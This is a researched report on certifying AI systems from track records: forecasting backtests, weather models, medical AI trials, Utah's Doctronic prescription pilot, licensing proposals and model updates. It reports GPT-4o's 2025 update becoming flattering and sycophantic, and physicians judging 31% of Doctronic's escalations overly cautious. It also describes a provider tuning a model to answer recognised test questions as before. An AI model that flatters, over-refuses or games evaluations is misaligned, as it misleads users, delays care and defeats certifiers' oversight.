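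Betting profits add little to this evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and nobody has published the results of everyone who tried something similar. Profit also depends on bet size, so a gambler who stakes everything each time can get rich or lose everything with the same forecasts.

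### Why backtests flatter language models

Researchers claimed that AI systems matched top forecasters before live tests supported the claim. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, most of them used backtests, which test a system on events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) divides the problems with evaluation into leaks of later information and the difficulty of extrapolating from a test to real forecasting.

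A language model may have read about the outcome during training, and asking it to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited in the Metaculus review, found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome. Searches can also leak outcomes, even when restricted to pages from before the event, because publishers update old pages and search engines sometimes record the wrong date.

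Even a small leak can reverse a ranking. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest on ForecastBench questions, while the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of search results. Leaked answers that reduced the error to zero on 2.7% of questions would account for the whole difference, since 0.111 × 0.973 = 0.108. One question can involve many searches, so the share of affected questions could be higher than 1.65%. The developers also ran a live test on 64 market questions, but said these were too few to distinguish the system from the market.

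Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, including whether a minister will resign before 2030. That question can be in the collection only if she has already resigned, because otherwise it would still be open. A system that uses this pattern can answer "yes" without any information about the minister.

Testers can also adjust a model's forecasts without adjusting people's. In a backtest by Phan and colleagues on 177 questions, a language model scored 0.0999 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. After the researchers recalibrated the model's probabilities, its score improved to 0.0934 and it appeared to beat the crowd, but they did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. A critic later found that the result did not hold on other questions.

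Backtests are still useful for building forecasters. The Metaculus review found that several developers who used strict date limits later did well in live tests. Some companies give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun the same questions after each change to see whether the forecasts improve. But after many reruns, the developer has fitted the system to those questions, so a certifier needs new ones.

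### Weather and hurricanes

Weather meets all the conditions for an informative record, and meteorological centres also have old models that they can run beside a new one.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tested its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System against real weather before adopting it. ECMWF's established model calculates the weather from the equations of physics, while the AI system learned patterns from decades of past weather. ECMWF began publishing experimental forecasts from the AI system in 2023 and made it operational in February 2025, but kept the physical model running, so the two could be compared on the same weather. ECMWF reported that the AI system was better on many measures, with gains of up to 20%, including for tropical cyclone tracks.

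The two records aren't fully independent. The AI system starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that ECMWF produces with its physical model. Its record therefore reflects the performance of both systems, and a fault in the physical model could also make the AI system's forecasts less accurate.

The choice of scoring rule matters even when forecasts are judged against real events. Suppose a storm will bring 100 millimetres of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if right and 20,000 if wrong, or 10,000 on average. A forecast of 50 millimetres for both towns always has an error of 5,000. This blurred forecast scores better, although it describes something that can't happen and hides the risk of a flood. Training a single-forecast system to reduce squared error pushes it towards blurring. In July 2025,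 ECMWF added a version of its AI system that produces many possible forecasts, which can show that either town might flood.

The US National Hurricane Center has verified its forecasts for decades. After a storm, it estimates the storm's track as accurately as it can and measures how far each forecast was from it. It compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, so missing the difficult storms can't improve a model's average. If a model's run finishes too late for forecasters to use, the Center scores an adjusted version of the previous run, because that is what they had available.

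Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecast its first Atlantic season in 2025. In a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physical model.

That is a large difference, but the season had only 13 named storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose ten of the storms each had 20 five-day forecasts, and errors within a storm had a correlation of 0.5. Those 200 forecasts would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones, by the earlier formula for grouped cases. A certifier would have good reason to certify the model as guidance for forecasters, but should wait for more seasons before deciding how it handles unusual storms.

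### Longer questions and questions with an "if"

Officials usually need to know more than what will happen in the next four months. They might ask how employment among people over sixty would change in ten years if they raised the retirement age. *AIA Forecaster* notes that live tests include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. The retirement question differs from these in topic, has a longer horizon, and is conditional on a policy change.

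AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's staff about a year after the test. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. A certifier can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If that happens one time in five, the certifier needs 1,000 forecasts to get 200 scores. Those 200 may also be unrepresentative, because the policies that governments adopt may differ from the ones they reject.

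An accurate conditional forecast may also fail to answer the official's question, because she wants to know what effect the policy would have. Governments tend to raise the retirement age when their finances are bad, which is often when jobs are scarce. A forecaster could correctly predict low employment after the retirement age goes up, even if the change itself increased employment.

Researchers can score causal forecasts against randomised experiments, provided the adviser commits to a prediction before the results come out. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, and did no worse on unpublished studies that it couldn't have read. This is good evidence of some causal skill, but the experiments measured effects on people's answers shortly after they had read a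 text. The institute is trying another approach with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows.

Almost all the evidence on long-range forecasting comes from human forecasters. In Tetlock's first study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. He and his colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change, so skill lasted longer in some subjects than in others. AI systems have no such record, because competent ones haven't existed for long enough. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most ForecastBench questions with known answers are those with the shortest horizons.

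A good general record can also fail to carry over to a new subject. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about risks to humanity, including AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters did no better than the specialists overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. The errors about AI may have had a single cause, since one wrong assumption about its pace would affect many answers. But a certifier can't predict which subject will be the next exception.

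A short-range record is therefore a reason to consult a system on a ten-year policy, but only a weak reason to follow its advice. The official could ask the system for interim forecasts, such as how many people will claim a pension in each of the next two years. Large errors would give her grounds to distrust the ten-year forecast. Her confidence should rise only a little if the interim forecasts are right, because a system can predict next year's claims from this year's even if it cannot predict the reform's effects.

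## Medical AI: trials, supervised pilots and proposed licences

Forecasting tests score an AI system's own answers. In medicine, the result also depends on what people tell the system and what they do with its reply. Researchers can measure the whole process by giving some people access to a system and comparing them with people who don't have it.

### The same model with patients and with clinicians

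Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK, published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read invented medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

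When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the fourth group.

In the transcripts, participants often left important details out of their messages. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, so many people must have seen the right answer and passed over it. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help.

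A better model might not help much if users omit symptoms or doubt its answers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that users mention the decisive symptom 75% of the time, the system then names the condition 90% of the time, and users believe it 50% of the time. Users would believe the right answer in about 34% of cases (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5). A system that always named the condition when told the symptom would raise this by less than four percentage points.

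The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that it did. Simulated patients wouldn't have been a safe substitute, because another language model playing the patient did considerably better than the real participants.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used GPT-4o in a tool that read clinicians' notes during visits and showed a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem it found. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

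These clinicians had already examined the patient and written up the case, and they could judge whether a warning made sense. Even so, they often left red warnings unresolved until Penda coached them on using the tool. The reviewers worked from written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care. Around 4% of patients in each group later said they didn't feel better, with no significant difference between the groups. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3.5% would take about 23,000 patients in each group, so the study can't show whether fewer errors made patients healthier.

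A certificate for "GPT-4o, medical advice" would cover both uses, even though only one of them helped. The certifier needs to test the model with the kind of person who will use it.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, was large enough to measure the rate of interval cancers, an outcome that matters to patients. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the image. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI system and 1.76 without it. The system also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

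The ratio of the two cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if the upper end of the interval stayed below 1.20, so it passed narrowly. The 106,000 participants had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the results took more than three years. Even so, the trial could show only that AI-supported screening was probably not much worse, and it may well be better.

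### How the Utah pilot works

Utah took a quicker route with Doctronic's system for renewing prescriptions, allowing its use under close supervision that relaxes as evidence builds up. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025.

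A patient creates an account, proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It recommends a renewal if everything fits the clinical guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a physician. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including melatonin and blood thinners.

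Review by physicians has three phases. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Phase | Which renewals physicians review | When | Upper bound if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | 1.2% |
| 2 | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | 5–10% each month | Afterwards | 1.5–3% for each month with 2,000 renewals |

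Samples accumulate in the third phase, which otherwise looks weakest. A year of sampling at 5% would cover 1,200 of those renewals. If all the samples were clean and the system hadn't changed in the meantime, the bound would fall to 0.25%. The agreement doesn't require random sampling, though, and samples Doctronic chose itself would be much weaker evidence.

Doctronic says it will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, but the agreement requires physicians to check every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase.

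The agreement names the measures for judging the system, including the share of requests it approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state therefore has to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, which a scoring rule fixed in advance should prevent.

There is no minimum period either. A popular service might see 250 patients in a day, so even 1,000 could pass through before most had finished a 30-day supply. By then the physicians could have reviewed every decision, but almost none of the outcomes would have occurred. The agreement schedules a review of clinical outcomes only in the third phase. Before that, Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but doesn't have to follow up with patients to look for it.

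The agreement is a temporary exemption from certain state rules, and the state says it is neither a certification nor an endorsement. Doctronic needs permission to mention the agreement in advertising. Still, the move from one phase to the next works like a certificate, because the state uses the system's record to decide how far people can rely on the system.

### 250 patients or 250 in each group

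Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico's report of January 2026, gave the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients overall. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve the move.

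The change makes the record much more informative about the riskier drugs. The agreement lists five drugs that prevent blood clots, counting aspirin. If patients had asked for all 192 drugs equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included about seven for those five. Seven renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. With 250 error-free renewals for the group, the upper limit falls to 1.2%. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if the groups match the classes, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list had left the first phase.

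Counting prescriptions instead of patients, however, makes the bound too low. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the system misunderstands a patient's history, it may get all her renewals wrong. If each patient renews two medicines in the same group and the correlation between errors is 0.5, the 250 prescriptions are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.8%.

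The agreement does not require the count to restart when Doctronic updates the system, although Doctronic promises regular updates and training on clinical outcomes in its proposal. A group of medicines could therefore reach 250 by combining counts from several versions, or reach it with one version and enter the second phase with another.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, including the 91% agreement rate for recommended renewals. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's physicians judged 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

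Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, the confidence interval for a 91% agreement rate would be about 84% to 95%. With 250, it would be about 87% to 94%.

The rule of three doesn't apply to this record, because the first physician disagreed with 9% of the 250 recommendations. If every disagreement were an error by the system, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 13%, not the 1.2% the rule would give. But many of the disagreements may not be errors. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. The second physician must therefore have agreed with the system in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed.

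This second opinion could raise the system's score but not lower it, because it covered only the cases the first physician had not approved. If a second physician had also checked the approvals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the recommendations. A fairer procedure would also send a random sample of approvals for a second review.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good reason not to treat 9% as the system's error rate. But if two competent physicians disagree about one renewal in eleven, their reviews can hardly distinguish a system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases from one that makes it in 3%.

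Doctronic analysed the disagreements itself and judged that the risk to patients ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate", which is more useful to know than the percentage. The state has since begun an independent review.

The 99.2% match with clinicians that Doctronic cited in its application came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, where the patient has a new complaint. The company's founders co-wrote the study. In the same study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Agreement on renewals isn't strictly comparable with agreement on urgent-care treatment plans, but physicians objected to about eleven times as many renewals as treatment plans. A record from one medical task was a poor guide to performance on another, even for the same company's system.

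Doctronic will probably change how often the system escalates cases to a physician. The state described the system's overcaution as good, but Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, because delays harm some patients. However, the newly approved cases would be ones that earlier versions had sent to a physician, so the existing record of approvals wouldn't include any like them.

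In August 2026, after about seven months in use, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement's initial term ran until October, and the pilot could continue after that only if the state decided it should.

### What the reviewing physicians could not see

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If a patient didn't mention her new kidney disease, neither the system nor the physician would know about it, and they would agree on a renewal that might harm her.

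In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a patient's full health record might add laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a hospital letter saying that someone had stopped the medicine. Surescripts mostly shows what pharmacies dispensed. The office concedes that the fuller record matters most in the care of chronic diseases, which is the pilot's work.

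The office nevertheless decided not to require access to patients' records. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out the people who need the service most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline both why.

The office also argues that ordinary renewals often involve no more information than the system uses. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little review, and a pharmacist in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's file. Existing practice is the right comparison for deciding whether to allow the system, but the office gives no error rate for those renewals, so it has shown only that the information is similar. A pharmacist who knows the patient may also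 notice things that a text conversation misses.

Part of the office's reasoning also seems inconsistent with its own proposals. It says that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same document, it proposes requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent clots and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine, all of which are on the list.

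A certifier could measure how often missing information leads to a wrong renewal. It could take a random sample of approved renewals, obtain the patients' full records with their consent, and ask independent physicians to decide again without seeing the system's answer. Even 300 patients would be enough to distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from one in ten.

### The dispute

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses the state's doctors, wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), sent the next day, noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. It said that every company had to submit a detailed safety plan and that the state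 vetted it thoroughly. Under the agreement, the board was entitled to the benchmark results, but it had no part in choosing the benchmarks.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) disputed that renewals are routine administration. A physician may need to notice that a condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a new medicine interacts with the old one. If so, a certifier would need to score the difficult renewals separately.

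In response to some of the criticism, the state set up a working group with the board and dropped two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine. Clinicians had warned about flecainide based on their knowledge of the drug, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. Expert inspection can catch rare and serious risks much sooner than a track record can.

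Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, thought the pilot deserved serious consideration. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, her concerns included the lack of information about the system's performance and the absence of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent review, which partly addresses these concerns.

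She also noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its memorandum, the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. The office now says that companies must insure themselves against such claims or be able to pay them, and that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal.

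The physician's name on a renewal gives less assurance than it seems to. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being named as the prescriber of a renewal the AI system authorised, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but a physician who is unlikely to be disciplined has less reason to check the system's work.

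TechTarget reports that Mello also worries about scope creep, in which permission for a narrow task gradually expands to cover riskier ones. Doctronic hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss medicines once it has shown that the system is safe. The current list has no injectable drugs, so a clean record on it would be weak evidence that the system is safe for injectables. The group-by-group rule partly addresses this, because a new group would start with no record of its own.

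The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like state law, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it won't intervene.

### Stricter terms for the later pilots

Utah has since approved other systems, including one from Legion Health that renews only psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots and agreements that let two large health systems test AI tools. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the three pilots: a system from August AI that renews prescriptions, one from Expect Fitness that plans pelvic floor exercises, and one from Nolla Health that treats acne.

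The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the system can start a treatment. It may prescribe only creams and gels, which have milder side effects than most of the drugs on Doctronic's list. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians will check prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% for the first stage and 0.75% for the second.

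This time the state has published pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require it to block the request or call in a physician. After a severe adverse event, every case returns to advance review.

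The agreement test would work fairly well even with 100 cases. A system that physicians agree with 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing, and one they agree with 97% of the time would have a 92% chance. The office refers to hundreds of cases, and with 300 the weaker system's chance would be well under 1%. The hard-stop test is much less demanding. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, a system that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%. The certifier could easily fix this by writing a few hundred test cases that should each trigger a hard stop.

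A 95% pass mark might also be too high for some kinds of work. If physicians reviewing prescription renewals agree with each other only about 91% of the time, even a flawless system could fail. A certifier should measure how often the reviewers agree before setting the mark.

HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the medical board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the expanded programme will also send new proposals to outside evaluators.

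### Proposals to license clinical AI

Utah's exemptions are temporary, and several groups have proposed permanent schemes. Eric Bressman and colleagues argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that licensing clinical AI like doctors may work better than regulating it as a medical device. A device usually has a narrow, fixed purpose, but a system that takes medical histories and recommends treatment does much of a practitioner's work. A licensing proposal from the University of Pennsylvania, where Bressman works, would require an examination, a period of supervised practice and regular renewal.

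Utah officials list a similar scheme among their long-term options. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would provide continuing enforcement. The Cicero Institute and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which both promote model laws to American states, have also proposed bills. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it.

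| Scheme | Evidence before use | Evidence under supervision | Evidence for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania proposal | Examination | Supervised practice | Regular renewal |
| Utah's licensing option | Training evaluated by the FDA | State-monitored "digital residency" | Enforcement by the licensing division |
| Doctronic agreement, as amended | Company's proposal and safety plan | Physicians' review of 250 prescriptions in each group, then of later renewals | Monthly sample of 5–10% |
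| Nolla pilot | Proposal reviewed by outside clinicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Monthly sample of at least 10%, and review of every adverse event |
| Healthy Technology Act | FDA and state authorisation | None specified | None specified |

Examinations are the easiest part of licensing for an AI system. Judging by Bean's study, the results can be a badly misleading guide to how well a system advises the public. Doctors' examination scores are linked to their patients' outcomes, but a licensing body couldn't assume that the same link holds for AI systems.

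The supervised period is more promising, but the comparison with a medical residency is loose. A resident works for years, while an AI system could finish its "residency" in a week, with an agreement rate as the only record. A licensing body would need to set a minimum length as well as a minimum number of cases, so that outcomes have time to appear. At renewal, it could then use outcomes that were not available when it granted the first licence.

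A licence as broad as a doctor's would also be unsuitable, because an AI system's skill at one task is weaker evidence of its skill at others than a doctor's is. A general licence for "clinical AI" would let a system's record on acne creams support its advice about heart failure. Utah's pilots are safer in this respect, since each covers one defined task and can be judged on evidence about that task.

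Utah lists clinical trials as a separate option, but it could run one during the supervised period. The state could offer renewals through the system to a random half of the patients who apply, let the rest renew as usual and compare the two groups after six months. If 20% of patients normally go a month without their medicine and the system would cut this to 15%, detecting the difference would take about 900 patients in each group. That is 1,800 in all, not many more than the 1,250 whose renewals physicians were to review under the original agreement. A trial of that size could show whether the system helps patients stay on their medicines, which was the reason for the pilot, but it couldn't rule out rare harms.

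## When the model changes: whether an old record covers a new version

The count of reviewed prescriptions in the Utah pilot doesn't have to restart when Doctronic updates its system, so the state could end up judging a new version by how an old one performed. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the update changed, which can be hard to find out.

### Different systems under one name

In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recount that OpenAI blamed an update trained with too much weight on users' immediate approval, and withdrew it within four days. Because the name "GPT-4o" stayed the same, users couldn't tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings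 still applied.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. By its own account, the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The trial measured much the same thing the training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal the fault. A certifier who scored the system by users' ratings might have seen the system's record improve.

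Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected less than 1% of requests to one model at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because its own tests hadn't picked up the problems users were reporting.

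Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a safety claim has two parts. The first is that some configuration passed a test, and the second is that the name a later user types still refers to that configuration. They call a claim "bound" if its name reliably refers to the tested configuration and "unbound" if it doesn't. An unbound claim may be true of the tested version, but a doctor can't tell whether that is the version she is using.

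To test whether a model name always refers to the same set-up, researchers used a code that OpenAI attached to some of its models' answers to identify the set-up behind each one. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names. Four of the names included a date, which researchers and auditors usually take to mean a frozen version. Each of those four still returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 19% of the answers under any name.

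OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what changes the code, so hardware may account for many of these differences, with no effect on the advice. But if every change counts as a new version, one dated name can cover dozens of versions in two months. A certifier couldn't build a separate record for each, so it needs a way to notice changes and tell which ones matter.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe two ways to detect changes to a model. A provider could run the model on protected hardware that signs each answer with a code computed from the exact configuration, so that any change would produce a different code. This needs the provider's cooperation and equipment that isn't yet available at commercial scale. An outsider could instead keep sending test questions and compare the answers with earlier ones, without the provider's cooperation. But a provider who recognised the questions could tune a new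 version to answer them as before, so the tester would have to disguise the questions as ordinary requests.

The company selling the adviser may not know about a change either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications depend on another company's language model, and that the application's owner has no control over that company's updates.

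### Records mature more slowly than models change

Even a certifier that could identify every version might not have time to judge each one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the top model had kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. New entrants to ForecastBench wait 50 days for a place on its main leaderboard, so a typical top model would lose its lead at about the time its first results appeared. Trials in medicine can take much longer. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months, and the Swedish trial of breast cancer screening took more than three years after the mammograms to produce its final results.

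Nobody has to switch when a better model comes out, and a clinic might do well to keep a version with a long record. But refusing all updates isn't safe either, because the developer may withdraw the old version, and its advice may become less accurate as medicines and guidelines change.

### Better on average, worse for some patients

A new version can have a higher average accuracy and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. Take the earlier example of blood-pressure and antidepressant renewals, and suppose an update has these effects on the same patients:

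| Renewals | Old version right | Newly right | Newly wrong | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 for blood pressure | 873 (97%) | 24 | 6 | 891 (99%) |
| 100 for depression | 77 (77%) | 6 | 14 | 69 (69%) |
| All 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 30 | 20 | 960 (96%) |

The developer could truthfully advertise a rise in accuracy from 95% to 96%, but the error rate for patients renewing antidepressants rose from 23% to 31%. The 20 negative flips are also likely to do more harm than ordinary errors, because the old version got those cases right and doctors may have learned not to check them.

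Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained an open language model on 2,000 medical questions, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Its accuracy on those rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers switched between right and wrong, which implies that about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another.

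The philosopher Joshua Hatherley gave the name "update opacity" to a related problem, in which even expert users can't say why a new version responds differently from the old one to the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) explain in *Update Opacity* that people learn from experience when to trust a system and how to interpret its warnings. A doctor might have found over several months that the system's warnings about kidney function were usually right and its warnings about duplicate prescriptions usually weren't. An update could reverse this without her knowing.

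Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the developer define levels of performance in advance, with the highest being, for example, accuracy above 90%. A drop to a lower level would trigger a review. Users would be told about a smaller change only if it crossed a separate threshold for affecting how they should use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley reject telling users nothing, but they also reject telling them about every change, because users would soon stop reading the notices.

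In the example above, overall accuracy rose, so a threshold on overall accuracy would trigger nothing. The developer would need thresholds for each group of patients and for the number of negative flips. The notice should also give doctors something they can act on, such as "check antidepressant renewals more carefully", rather than a description of how the developer retrained the model.

### What a better replacement inherits

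Developers usually believe that a new version is better than the old one. If they are right, it seems the new version should perform at least as well as the old record shows. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) examined this reasoning in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*. Their conservative Bayesian method combines the evidence about the old system with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement, and assumes nothing more favourable about the new system than these support.

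One reason for caution is that doubts about the old system and doubts about the change can add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old system's error rate is below 1%, and 90% sure that the new system's error rate is no higher. The new error rate can be above 1% only if at least one of these beliefs is false. The chance of that is at most 15% (5% + 10%), so she can be at least 85% sure that the new system meets the 1% standard.

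More surprisingly, they found that starting from the assumption that the new system is only as good as the old one, which seems cautious, can make the assessor too optimistic after the new system passes a test. This can happen even if she is certain that the new system is better.

In an invented example, the assessor thinks the old system's error rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The new system then handles 1,000 cases without an error. The middle column below assumes that the new system has the same error rate as the old one. The last column assumes that if the old system's rate was 1 in 100, the new system's rate is 1 in 1,000.

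| | Same as the old system | Better than the old system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible error rates, equally likely before the test | 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a clean test at the higher rate | 0.004% | 37% |
| Chance that the higher rate is the true one, after a clean test | 0.005% | 29% |
| Expected error rate after a clean test | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,800 |

A thousand error-free cases practically rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000. The replacement removed the errors that were common enough for the test to catch and left some that were too rare. An assessor who started from the old system's record would therefore expect fewer than a third as many errors as she should.

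With AI systems, the belief that the new version is better also needs checking. A developer may base it on higher average scores across many subjects, but those scores don't show that the new version is better at prescription renewals.

### A bound that needs no new answers

A certifier can avoid relying on anyone's belief in an improvement by running both versions on the same cases. If the new version is wrong about a case, then either the old version gave the same answer and was wrong too, or the two versions disagreed. It follows that

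new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

If the old version was wrong on 1% of cases and the two versions disagree on 3%, the new version is wrong on at most 4%. The certifier can calculate this limit without knowing the right answer to any new case.

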